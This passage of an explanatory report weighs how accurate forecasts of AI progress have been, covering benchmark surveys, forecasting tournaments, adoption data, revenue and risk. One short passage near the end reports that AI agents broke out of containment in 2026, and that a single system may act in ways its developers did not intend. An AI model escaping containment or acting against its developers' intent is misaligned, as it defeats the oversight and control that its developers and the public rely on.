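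Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, later scored his own forecasts and those of several groups. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and those who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders.

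Todd forecast faster progress than most of the panel, but two of his forecasts still proved far too slow. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, he forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters or the public. The actual score was 53% at the end of 2025. His forecast that the 80% time horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026 still looked on track in October. Three of his five formal forecasts stayed within his stated ranges.

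Todd has argued for some time that very powerful AI may arrive soon, so a finding that almost everyone expected slower progress suits him. But the institute publishes the panel's forecasts, and anyone can look up the scores. His judgement that company leaders were only a little too optimistic is more debatable. He writes that if they said something would happen in six months, a reader who allowed six to 18 months would have done well. By the same ratio, a forecast of five years would mean five to 15, which is a large difference to someone planning safeguards.

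Superforecasters have since become less cautious. In 2022 they predicted slower progress than the experts did on every AI result in the table above. In spring 2026 their median forecast for when AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd blames his misses largely on how he handled a change in trend. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a pace about halfway between the old one and the new one, but the new one continued.

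Suppose a time horizon of one hour was doubling every eight months and recently began doubling every four. In 16 months it would reach four hours on the old trend and 16 on the new one. A forecaster who thinks the two equally likely might say eight hours, which will be wrong by a factor of two whichever trend continues. If the same person answers ten questions this way, all ten answers will be wrong in the same direction, because they all depend on whether the faster trend lasts. A long list of low forecasts from 2025 may therefore come from a single mistake. The forecasts from 2021 and 2022 that missed need another explanation, because they predate the faster trend.

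Another mistake was to read percentage scores as if equal steps meant equal progress. Todd had not fully appreciated that, when AI improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, and not to one from 10% to 12%. Since no score can go above 100%, a convenient way to handle this is to work with the odds of success, p/(1 − p), where *p* is the share of tasks solved. If steady progress doubles the odds every six months, a score that starts at 2% rises like this:

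2% → 4% → 8% → 14% → 25% → 40% → 57% → 72%

The last figure comes after three and a half years. Someone who saw the first step and added two points every six months would expect 16% by then. The curve flattens again near the top, so forecasters can also overestimate progress. Epoch AI found that some people who overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score for 2025 had reasoned that benchmarks rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve.

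Many forecasters also distrust a simple extension of the trend. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, was 62% for the end of 2025, and the result was 82%. Epoch AI read a few dozen participants' explanations and found that some had pointed to the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the trend. Many also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking might attract unwelcome scrutiny.

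The Persuasion Tournament offers some support for extrapolating from trends. Individual participants failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend on each question, and even the groups' median forecasts did not clearly beat it. But individuals also failed to beat a formula that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. The results are therefore weak evidence for extrapolating AI progress in particular.

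Extrapolating from early results would have underestimated progress on MATH. The 2021 paper that introduced the benchmark reported that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. Google's Minerva, trained on a large amount of mathematical text, then beat that trend. The best score on FrontierMath jumped similarly, from 2% when the AI Digest opened its survey to 24% with OpenAI's o3 at the end of 2024. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's score was already higher than the median that earlier participants had forecast for the end of 2025. Participants who answered after o3's result gave much higher forecasts.

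A forecaster can't put a date on a jump like that, but can allow for one by giving a wide range. Steinhardt thinks most novices make their ranges too narrow. His median forecast for the 2024 MATH score was about 80%, almost the same as the tournament's AI experts gave. But he gave a 5% chance to scores above 97.5%, while the experts' range stopped at 95%.

### Whether benchmarks exaggerate progress

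Critics object that benchmark scores rise quickly because companies work to raise them. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. Critics also say that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. RE-Bench, for example, tests AI on machine-learning research problems that give quick, clear feedback. Real AI research may involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once, so a model that scores high on RE-Bench may not be able to do it.

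Companies' efforts to raise the score do little to excuse the low forecasts. Forecasters were predicting the score itself and knew that companies would try to raise it. Some gave higher forecasts for that reason. These efforts matter more when someone uses the score to judge what AI can do on other tasks, because a company may have trained its model on very similar tasks, or the answers may have leaked into its training data.

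Unsolved math problems largely avoid the problem of leaked answers, because nobody knows the answers yet. Forecasts have also been furthest off in this area. Todd reports that in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The median answer was about 2054.

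OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. It released 377 further results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. AI had solved two Millennium Prize problems in three months, about 28 years before the researchers' median date for the first.

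Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, far too many to check by hand. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers instead checked the computer code within a day. Experts had already confirmed that the hypothesis was stated correctly in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was the one in Mathlib, and several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, verified the steps. A model can get a benchmark question right by luck or from memory, but neither would produce a proof that passes these checks.

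The LEAP panel had come closer than the researchers in the survey. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. The panel's question was easier to satisfy than the survey's because it counted substantial help, which matters here because Alpöge had guided Claude for months. A 60% chance by 2040 doesn't rule out success in 2026, but few people expected it so soon. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He had thought that solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, might be a long way from having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the advance. Gary Marcus called his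 July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

A case based on mathematics alone picks out the biggest surprise among dozens of survey questions. A list of executives' missed deadlines is selective in the other direction. The tournament is less open to this objection because its organisers fixed the questions in 2022, and AI also did better on those than either group had thought likely. The complaint about tidy tasks is still partly right because, as Marcus pointed out, most other work has no equivalent of a proof checker. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026.

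## The case that group forecasts were about right

A third view is that pooled forecasts, which combine many people's answers into one, have overestimated AI progress about as often as they have underestimated it. Forecasters have still sometimes been badly wrong about particular tasks. The evidence comes mainly from a 2016 survey of AI researchers, a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus and the AI Digest's survey about 2025.

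A group's forecasts can be inaccurate even if they don't lean in either direction on average. If someone guesses the heights of 100 strangers and is 15 centimetres too high for half and 15 centimetres too low for the rest, the average error is zero, but the guesses are of little use.

### The 2016 survey of researchers

The 2016 AI Impacts survey covered 32 narrow tasks as well as high-level machine intelligence. Researchers estimated in how many years each task would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in under a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, compared the median answers with what AI had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because a feasible task could still take a lab up to a year, Levermore used the researchers' probabilities for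 five and a half years. The table shows some of the tasks.

| Task | Years to 10% chance | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win at Angry Birds | 2 | 4 | 6 | No |
| Win at StarCraft | 2 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as humans | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | No |
| Answer factual questions better than experts | 3 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Write good Python code | 3 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
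| Answer open-ended questions well | 5 | 10 | 15 | Yes |
| Devise and prove top-level theorems | 10 | 50 | 90 | No |

The researchers' probabilities implied that about nine of the 32 tasks would be done, and Levermore judged that ten were. The total was close partly because errors cancelled out. The researchers gave eight tasks at least an even chance, but four of those, laundry and three kinds of video game, had not been done. They gave the other 24 less than an even chance, but six of those had been done, all involving language, speech, programming or video.

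The researchers' average Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers knew something about which tasks would be achieved first. But giving every task the same chance, nine in 32, would have scored about 0.22. Most of the researchers' success therefore came from expecting roughly the right amount of progress overall.

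Levermore tested whether the researchers' forecasts tended to be too early or too late by checking whether different dates would have scored better. Shifting every forecast later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened their score to 0.26, and shifting them earlier by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. Shifts by a factor of 1.2 also made the score worse, to 0.25 for later dates and 0.24 for earlier ones.

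Two tasks from the table show how the test works. The researchers gave AI a 50% chance of winning at StarCraft within five years, and the same chance of answering factual questions. Multiplying the forecast times by 1.5 moves the 50% point to seven and a half years for both tasks, which leaves each with only a 10% chance by the cut-off. AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players by then, so the penalty for that forecast falls from 0.25 to 0.01. But the penalty for the other forecast rises from 0.25 to 0.81, because AI had succeeded at answering factual questions. Over all 32 tasks, the losses outweighed the gains whether the dates were moved later or earlier. The test therefore counts against the idea that researchers in 2016 were generally too optimistic or too cautious, but it cannot detect opposite errors on different kinds of task.

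With only 32 tasks, a single verdict can noticeably change the score. Levermore first published a score of 0.19 and corrected it to 0.21 after a reader disputed two verdicts. Readers still disputed others in the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forum version of the analysis. Levermore had ruled that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would earn high marks, partly because a teacher had given two ChatGPT history essays 9 out of 20 or less. Counting that task as done would raise the number of completed tasks to 11 and worsen the score to 0.24, barely better than answering 50% for every task. Forecasts with dates 1.5 times later or earlier would still do worse, both scoring 0.29.

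Levermore also counted the tasks that labs had done, although the survey had asked what they could do. For example, the researchers were confident that AI would beat people at Angry Birds, and it may have failed to mainly because no leading lab seriously tried. Levermore estimated that between 7 and 15 tasks had been done. If the true number was near 15, the researchers had clearly expected too little progress.

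### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a forecasting tournament with prize money and 111 questions about AI. The questions were about outcomes between six months and more than six years away. An analysis that Open Philanthropy (2023) published covers the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

For each question, Metaculus combined the participants' forecasts into a probability curve. The analysis measured how much of the curve lay below the actual result. A figure of 90% means that progress was near the top of what the group thought likely, and 10% near the bottom. If a group doesn't tend to predict too much or too little progress, and its ranges are the right width, the figures should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Across the 69 questions, a statistical test found no evidence that the spread was uneven.

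The pattern differed by type of question. Participants underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but that error was small enough to be due to chance.

These errors cancel in the total, but they are not equally informative about AI progress. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and do little AI work. Others concerned the price of graphics chips, which rose because of supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The number of new papers over six months may depend mostly on when conferences fall. The benchmark questions come closest to measuring what AI can do, and participants were too cautious on those. The tournament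 therefore gives about as much support to the view that AI moved faster than predicted as to the view that group forecasts were about right.

The forecasts were not very accurate either. Metaculus's scoring rule gives zero to a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the whole range, and higher scores are better. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of the same type on the site. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before anyone knew the answer, which is unusual for Metaculus.

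About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread. That figure is hard to interpret, because even someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice will beat an even spread on only two throws in three. In its own review of 152 AI questions, Metaculus concluded that its forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. A smaller Metaculus tournament from late 2019 and early 2020 had better scores and also had no overall lean, but it had too few questions to compare different kinds.

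### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest ran its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. For each benchmark, it gave respondents a description of the tasks, the best AI score so far and, where possible, a human score. The group forecast is the median of the individual medians. The results below are from Epoch AI.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
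|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and an engineer's reference solution scores 1. The forecast was almost exactly right, but the result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks rival models might have scored higher if tested, which would have made the forecast too low.

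The FrontierMath forecast was close because two groups of forecasters erred in opposite directions. OpenAI announced o3's score of about 24% on 20 December, while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30 points below the eventual result among people who had already answered, and about 10 points above it among those who answered afterwards. The combined median of 40% fell between the two. The later group may have overshot because they started from OpenAI's own measurement, while the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, which tend to give lower scores. Epoch AI's best figure for o3 was 18.7%.

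Respondents underestimated progress on OSWorld. Computer-science students completed 72.4% of its tasks, and AI had matched that by the end of 2025. Some had expected slow progress because models were bad at reading a screen, but AI can do many of the tasks without looking at one. The benchmark's maintainers also changed most of the tasks in July, so the final score isn't for quite the same test.

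The 20-point miss on Cybench was partly due to an outdated starting score, in addition to the causes evident in respondents' explanations. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the survey listed 35% as the best existing score because they did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If respondents had started from 45% and expected the odds of success to grow by the same factor as they did from 35%, they would have forecast about 71%, which would have halved the error.

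Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI later found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had tested. The median forecast of 88% therefore required one model to solve slightly more problems than all of those models combined.

A much smaller group, with 8 to 12 people per question, answered some of the same questions on Metaculus. According to Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, the group forecast 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified, 70.3% for Cybench and 70.8% for OSWorld. Its forecasts were also too high for programming and too low for cybersecurity.

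About a third of the AI Digest's respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained it, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. This is the survey's best evidence that forecasters were about right, because respondents judged their own uncertainty well and were also close on most scores.

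### Who the respondents were

Most of the 421 respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. In spring 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast when most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming it comes this century. Their median answer was 2050, even though the panel's definition left out physical work, which should have made the date earlier.

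The respondents' good benchmark forecasts don't show that their early dates for high-level machine intelligence are right. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that, read naively, the results suggest AI is roughly on track to reach it in 2030. But respondents who expected it after 2030 forecast the benchmarks just as well, with a very slight lead that could easily be chance. People with earlier dates tended to forecast higher scores, though someone can expect high scores and still hold a late date. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects powerful AI to take decades because he doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards it well, and a year of benchmark results can't settle whether he is right.

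### Whether the record holds in 2026

Several forecasts for 2026 have already proved too low, including some from people who did well on 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, made a forecast of time horizons in January 2026 that soon proved too cautious. That month Cotra also made an easier and a harder forecast in each of five areas, giving the easier ones about an 80% chance of coming true by the end of the year and the harder ones about a 20% chance.

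Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored the ten forecasts in August. AI had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours and earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Video was roughly on schedule, and no AI had come close to organising a wedding. Cotra judged that, overall, AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than forecast. However, she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

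Progress in mathematics has also upset the balance of errors in the 2016 survey. The researchers gave AI even odds of winning the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, within 35 years, and of devising and proving top-level theorems within 50. Ten years later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The survey's errors happened to offset each other in 2023, but later ones may not.

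The AI Digest's results may differ from the low forecasts of other groups because its questions were easier. Predicting a score one year ahead, with the latest score shown, takes less foresight than predicting when AI will first be able to do a task. The respondents also followed AI closely. Many researchers apparently did not, since in the 2022 AI Impacts survey they predicted that at least one task AI could already do was still several years away.

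But forecasts with short deadlines can also be wrong. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best score in 2026 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert predicted 14%, rising to 33% by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems, so the model needed to solve five, but the experts had still expected that to take five years.

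Such surprises also affected the AI Digest's respondents. About two-thirds of them answered after the o3 announcement, which had already shown the year's largest jump in mathematics. Those who answered in the three weeks before it were following the same trends, but their FrontierMath forecasts were far off. The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Its forecasts can be checked at the end of December.

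## Whether to measure what AI can do or how much it is used

Most of the forecasts graded so far were about what AI can do in tests. People who think AI is advancing fast usually point to test results, while those who think it is advancing slowly point to how little has changed in work, economic output and daily life. Both can be right about the same year. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who observed that models are becoming impressive as fast as people who expected powerful AI soon predicted, but useful only as fast as those who expected it later predicted.

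The forecasting record of Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, fits that remark. In 2021 he wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) calls his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but says his predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong even in direction, which he has conceded.

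### Why use may lag behind ability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the best-known argument for measuring how much AI is used. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* appeared in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They compare AI with electricity and expect it to transform the economy, but "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in *Lab vs. Life*). They divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, describe the stages roughly as follows.

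| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of people working with and without AI | The gap between doing a task once and doing it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | The time it takes to learn, and safety concerns |
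| Reorganisation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Narayanan illustrates the first gap with law. A model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions. Lawyers need a product that can handle a real case without inventing precedents, and many models that score well can't be trusted to do that.

Once a good product exists, people still have to learn to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Usage rose sharply only when GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. They call this "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new ability in a day, but most of them may not use it for years.

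The last stage is usually the slowest, because it needs many people to change together. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little until they rebuilt their factories around electric power, decades later. Some organisations never get that far. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although everyone involved knows how much the delay costs.

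The later stages therefore mostly determine how long the whole process takes. Suppose invention takes 2 years, making a good product takes 2 more, learning to use it takes 5, and reorganising around it takes 15, for a total of 24 years. If researchers became twice as fast, invention would take 1 year and the total would fall only to 23.

This argument doesn't require AI research to slow down. Interest in the essay surged when GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor called this strange, because they had never predicted that AI's abilities would stall. They added that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone doubt their view either. By that standard, the mathematical results of 2026 don't count against their view.

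Narayanan makes one claim about ability itself. He argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption will slow invention too. His example is driverless cars, which needed years on real roads. The claim has held up less well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a model's work and the model can practise without customers.

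### Whether AI speeds up programmers

Programming is a good place to test the second stage, since programmers took up AI early and models score well on programming benchmarks. METR, the group that measures time horizons, ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had believed that AI was making them faster.

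METR (2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the original group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new group, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

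METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

This can greatly distort a trial. Suppose a developer has five tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and five that take 20 hours each without it and two with it. Together, the ten tasks take 120 hours without AI and 30 with it, a saving of 75%. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial will show no saving.

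Lower pay may also have discouraged people from taking part, since METR cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models seem to speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

The 2025 trial is still good evidence that high benchmark scores don't guarantee a useful product. It is poor evidence about AI in late 2026, although people who think progress is slow often cite it. The developers' reluctance to work without AI suggests that the tools had become much more useful within a year. We can't tell from their reluctance how much more useful, because developers had also liked the tools when the tools were slowing them down.

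### Use at work

The most detailed figures on use come from a quarterly survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The table shows results from *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog.

| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
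| Share of work hours in which they used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Many people use AI for a small part of their work. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that in more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses it. But among specific tasks, such as preparing research reports or driving trucks, it found fewer than 3% for which most of the people who do the task use AI. A Gallup poll found that 12% of US employees used AI every day in late 2025, according to Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*.

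The details support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of what slows adoption. Based on the tasks in their jobs, 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would be expected to use AI, but only 16.8% do. The economists mention privacy rules and the consequences of errors as likely reasons. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, so use per person may keep growing even if the models stop improving.

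AI use has grown slowly, but faster than experts had forecast. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page, quotes a report from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which expected AI to assist with 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. If the actual share rose steadily between the two dates in the table, it was about 5.7% at the end of 2025.

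The experts may have been misled by the data they started from. An early estimate from the same survey, cited in Narayanan's slides, put the share between 0.5% and 3.5% in 2024. The economists' current figure for that year is 4.1%, already above the experts' forecast for 2025. At the recent pace, the share would reach about 8% at the end of 2027, as the experts expected, but only about 12% at the end of 2030. Their forecast of 18% for 2030 therefore requires adoption to speed up.

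Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor think the comparison is misleading because Instagram is of little use until a person's friends join, whereas ChatGPT was useful from the first day, and because Netflix required a subscription. They also note that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users. Both sides accept that people tried AI unusually quickly, but they disagree about whether this is good evidence of how soon people will reorganise their work around it.

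### Output and jobs

AI has so far had a small effect on the economy as a whole. Bick and colleagues estimated from surveys in early 2025 that AI was saving 1.6% of work hours and had raised US labor productivity by 1.3% since the release of ChatGPT, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. By the same ratio, the savings of 2.2% in spring 2026 would mean a gain of about 1.8% since the release, or roughly half a percentage point a year. US productivity usually grows by one or two percent a year, and the rate varies a good deal, so an effect of that size is hard to detect in official statistics.

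Even that estimate may be too high, since it relies on workers' own reports of the time they save, and the developers in METR's 2025 study badly misjudged theirs. Savings also vary widely between workers. In the survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), workers who had used AI in the past week spent 3.8% less time working on average. About half of them saw almost no change, some saved more than 20% of their time, and a few took longer.

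Researchers have looked for job losses by comparing occupations that AI could affect a lot with occupations it could affect little. Most have found no clear decline in employment in the first group relative to the second. But *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) shows that people were using AI too little for these studies to prove much. Its two main estimates assume that AI use rises in proportion to how much AI could affect an occupation. Neither can rule out even the extreme case in which employment fell by the full share of work hours that AI assisted with. The lack of visible job losses when AI assists with 6% of work hours is therefore weak evidence of what would happen at 30%.

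### What revenue shows

Revenue is the strongest evidence that AI has become useful faster than expected. At the end of 2025, the leading AI companies' annualized revenue (what they would earn in a year at their current rate) was $30.4 billion, almost double the $16 billion that the AI Digest's respondents had forecast.

Epoch AI considered whether the respondents had misread the question or started from old data. Few seem to have misread it. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and only two clearly meant the total for the year. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, since the true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

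Revenue grew even faster in early 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated that it was growing eightfold a year at the leading companies, excluding Google, whose AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its business. At that pace, $30.4 billion at the end of 2025 would become about $100 billion by the end of July 2026. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. It is easier to train a model to do well on a test than to persuade customers to keep paying for something that doesn't help them.

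Revenue can understate how useful AI is. Many people pay nothing for it, and competition from models that anyone can download for free keeps prices down, so customers may get far more value than they pay for.

It can also overstate AI's usefulness to society. Firms may buy AI before they know whether it will help, or because their rivals have it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this in law, where both sides in a dispute can use AI to produce more documents without the courts settling cases any better. A lawsuit in which each side spends $10,000 on AI adds $20,000 to revenue, even if it ends as it would have without AI.

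Fast revenue growth can also have a small effect on the economy, because revenue started from almost nothing. The $30.4 billion came from customers worldwide but equals only about 0.1% of annual US output. Even $100 billion would be about a third of a percent. Patel's remark therefore needs a qualification. Customers found AI useful enough to pay for it much sooner than forecasters expected, but the effects on output and jobs have stayed small, as people who forecast later dates predicted.

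The public's reaction has also been mild. The AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Some respondents expected job losses to alarm people, but that didn't happen.

### Which harms depend on wide use

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from their four stages that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. They argue that society therefore has many chances to step in and can worry less about how fast AI's abilities improve.

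This argument is convincing for harms that need many people or organisations to use AI, such as mass unemployment, or companies and governments handing so many decisions to AI that they can't easily take them back. If workers use AI for 6% of their hours, a serious flaw in the models can disrupt only part of the economy. Slow adoption also gives regulators time to see problems in the first organisations that use AI before the rest follow.

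Harms in private life can spread faster, because people can start talking to a chatbot without waiting for an organisation to change how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI companions, and the delusions some people developed while using flattering chatbots, surprised most observers. In the St. Louis Fed survey, 62% of adults were using AI by May 2026, but only 45% of workers were using it for their jobs.

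Misuse by a few people doesn't depend on how widely AI is used. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon needs access to only one capable model. OpenAI's risk levels, which the AI Digest asked about, measure this kind of danger. A model reaches the "high" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks if it gives meaningful help to someone with only basic training, such as an introductory biology course. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met that standard in 2025. Many respondents had underestimated this risk. They argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat, and overlooked the help models could give beginners.

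Slow adoption also offers little protection from a single system that acts in ways its developers did not intend. AI agents broke out of containment in 2026, which Scott Aaronson counted among the year's alarming events, and their escape did not depend on most businesses using AI. The danger depends on what the system can do and what it can reach through a network, and economic statistics don't measure either of these.

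AI companies can also use a new model long before the public does. Anthropic's researchers were working with its Mythos Preview model before the company fully released it. Todd describes an internal survey in which one of 18 researchers thought the model could already replace an entry-level colleague. These companies have the skills, software and incentive to reorganise quickly, so most of the barriers in the last two stages hardly apply to them. If their models speed up AI research, other people may face much more capable systems before adapting to the current ones.

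Narayanan and Kapoor reply with a safety argument that doesn't rest on slow adoption, and they say it is largely separate from their argument about the economy. They argue that people can keep AI under control even if its goals are not fully aligned with theirs, and that this is not especially hard. They also favour making society more resilient, so that it can absorb shocks and recover from them. They doubt that AI could become superintelligent by improving itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the technology, but they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. Survey figures on workplace use can't settle any of these points, so someone who finds the economic argument convincing still needs separate reasons to think that a very capable system would be safe.

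Slow adoption can make some harms worse, because defences have to spread too. Suppose attackers and hospitals get access on the same day to a model that finds flaws in software. An attacker can start using it that week, but a hospital that takes a year to approve new software will be exposed in the meantime. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may come gradually at first but warns against slowing down defenders while attackers speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor also want useful AI to spread faster.

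## Whether the pace of progress is rising

AI companies use their own models to build the next ones. If that speeds up research, better models will arrive sooner and speed it up further. Forecasts based on the past pace would then predict advances later than they happen, by a growing margin. Some researchers think this feedback loop has begun at Anthropic. Others think the company has had a one-off gain, or that rapid progress on well-defined tasks is a poor guide to progress on the harder parts of research.

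### How fast time horizons are growing

METR measures how fast time horizons grow by their doubling time, which was about seven months in data from 2019 to 2024. Later estimates are all shorter.

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to 2024 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Outside reanalysis of METR's data | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
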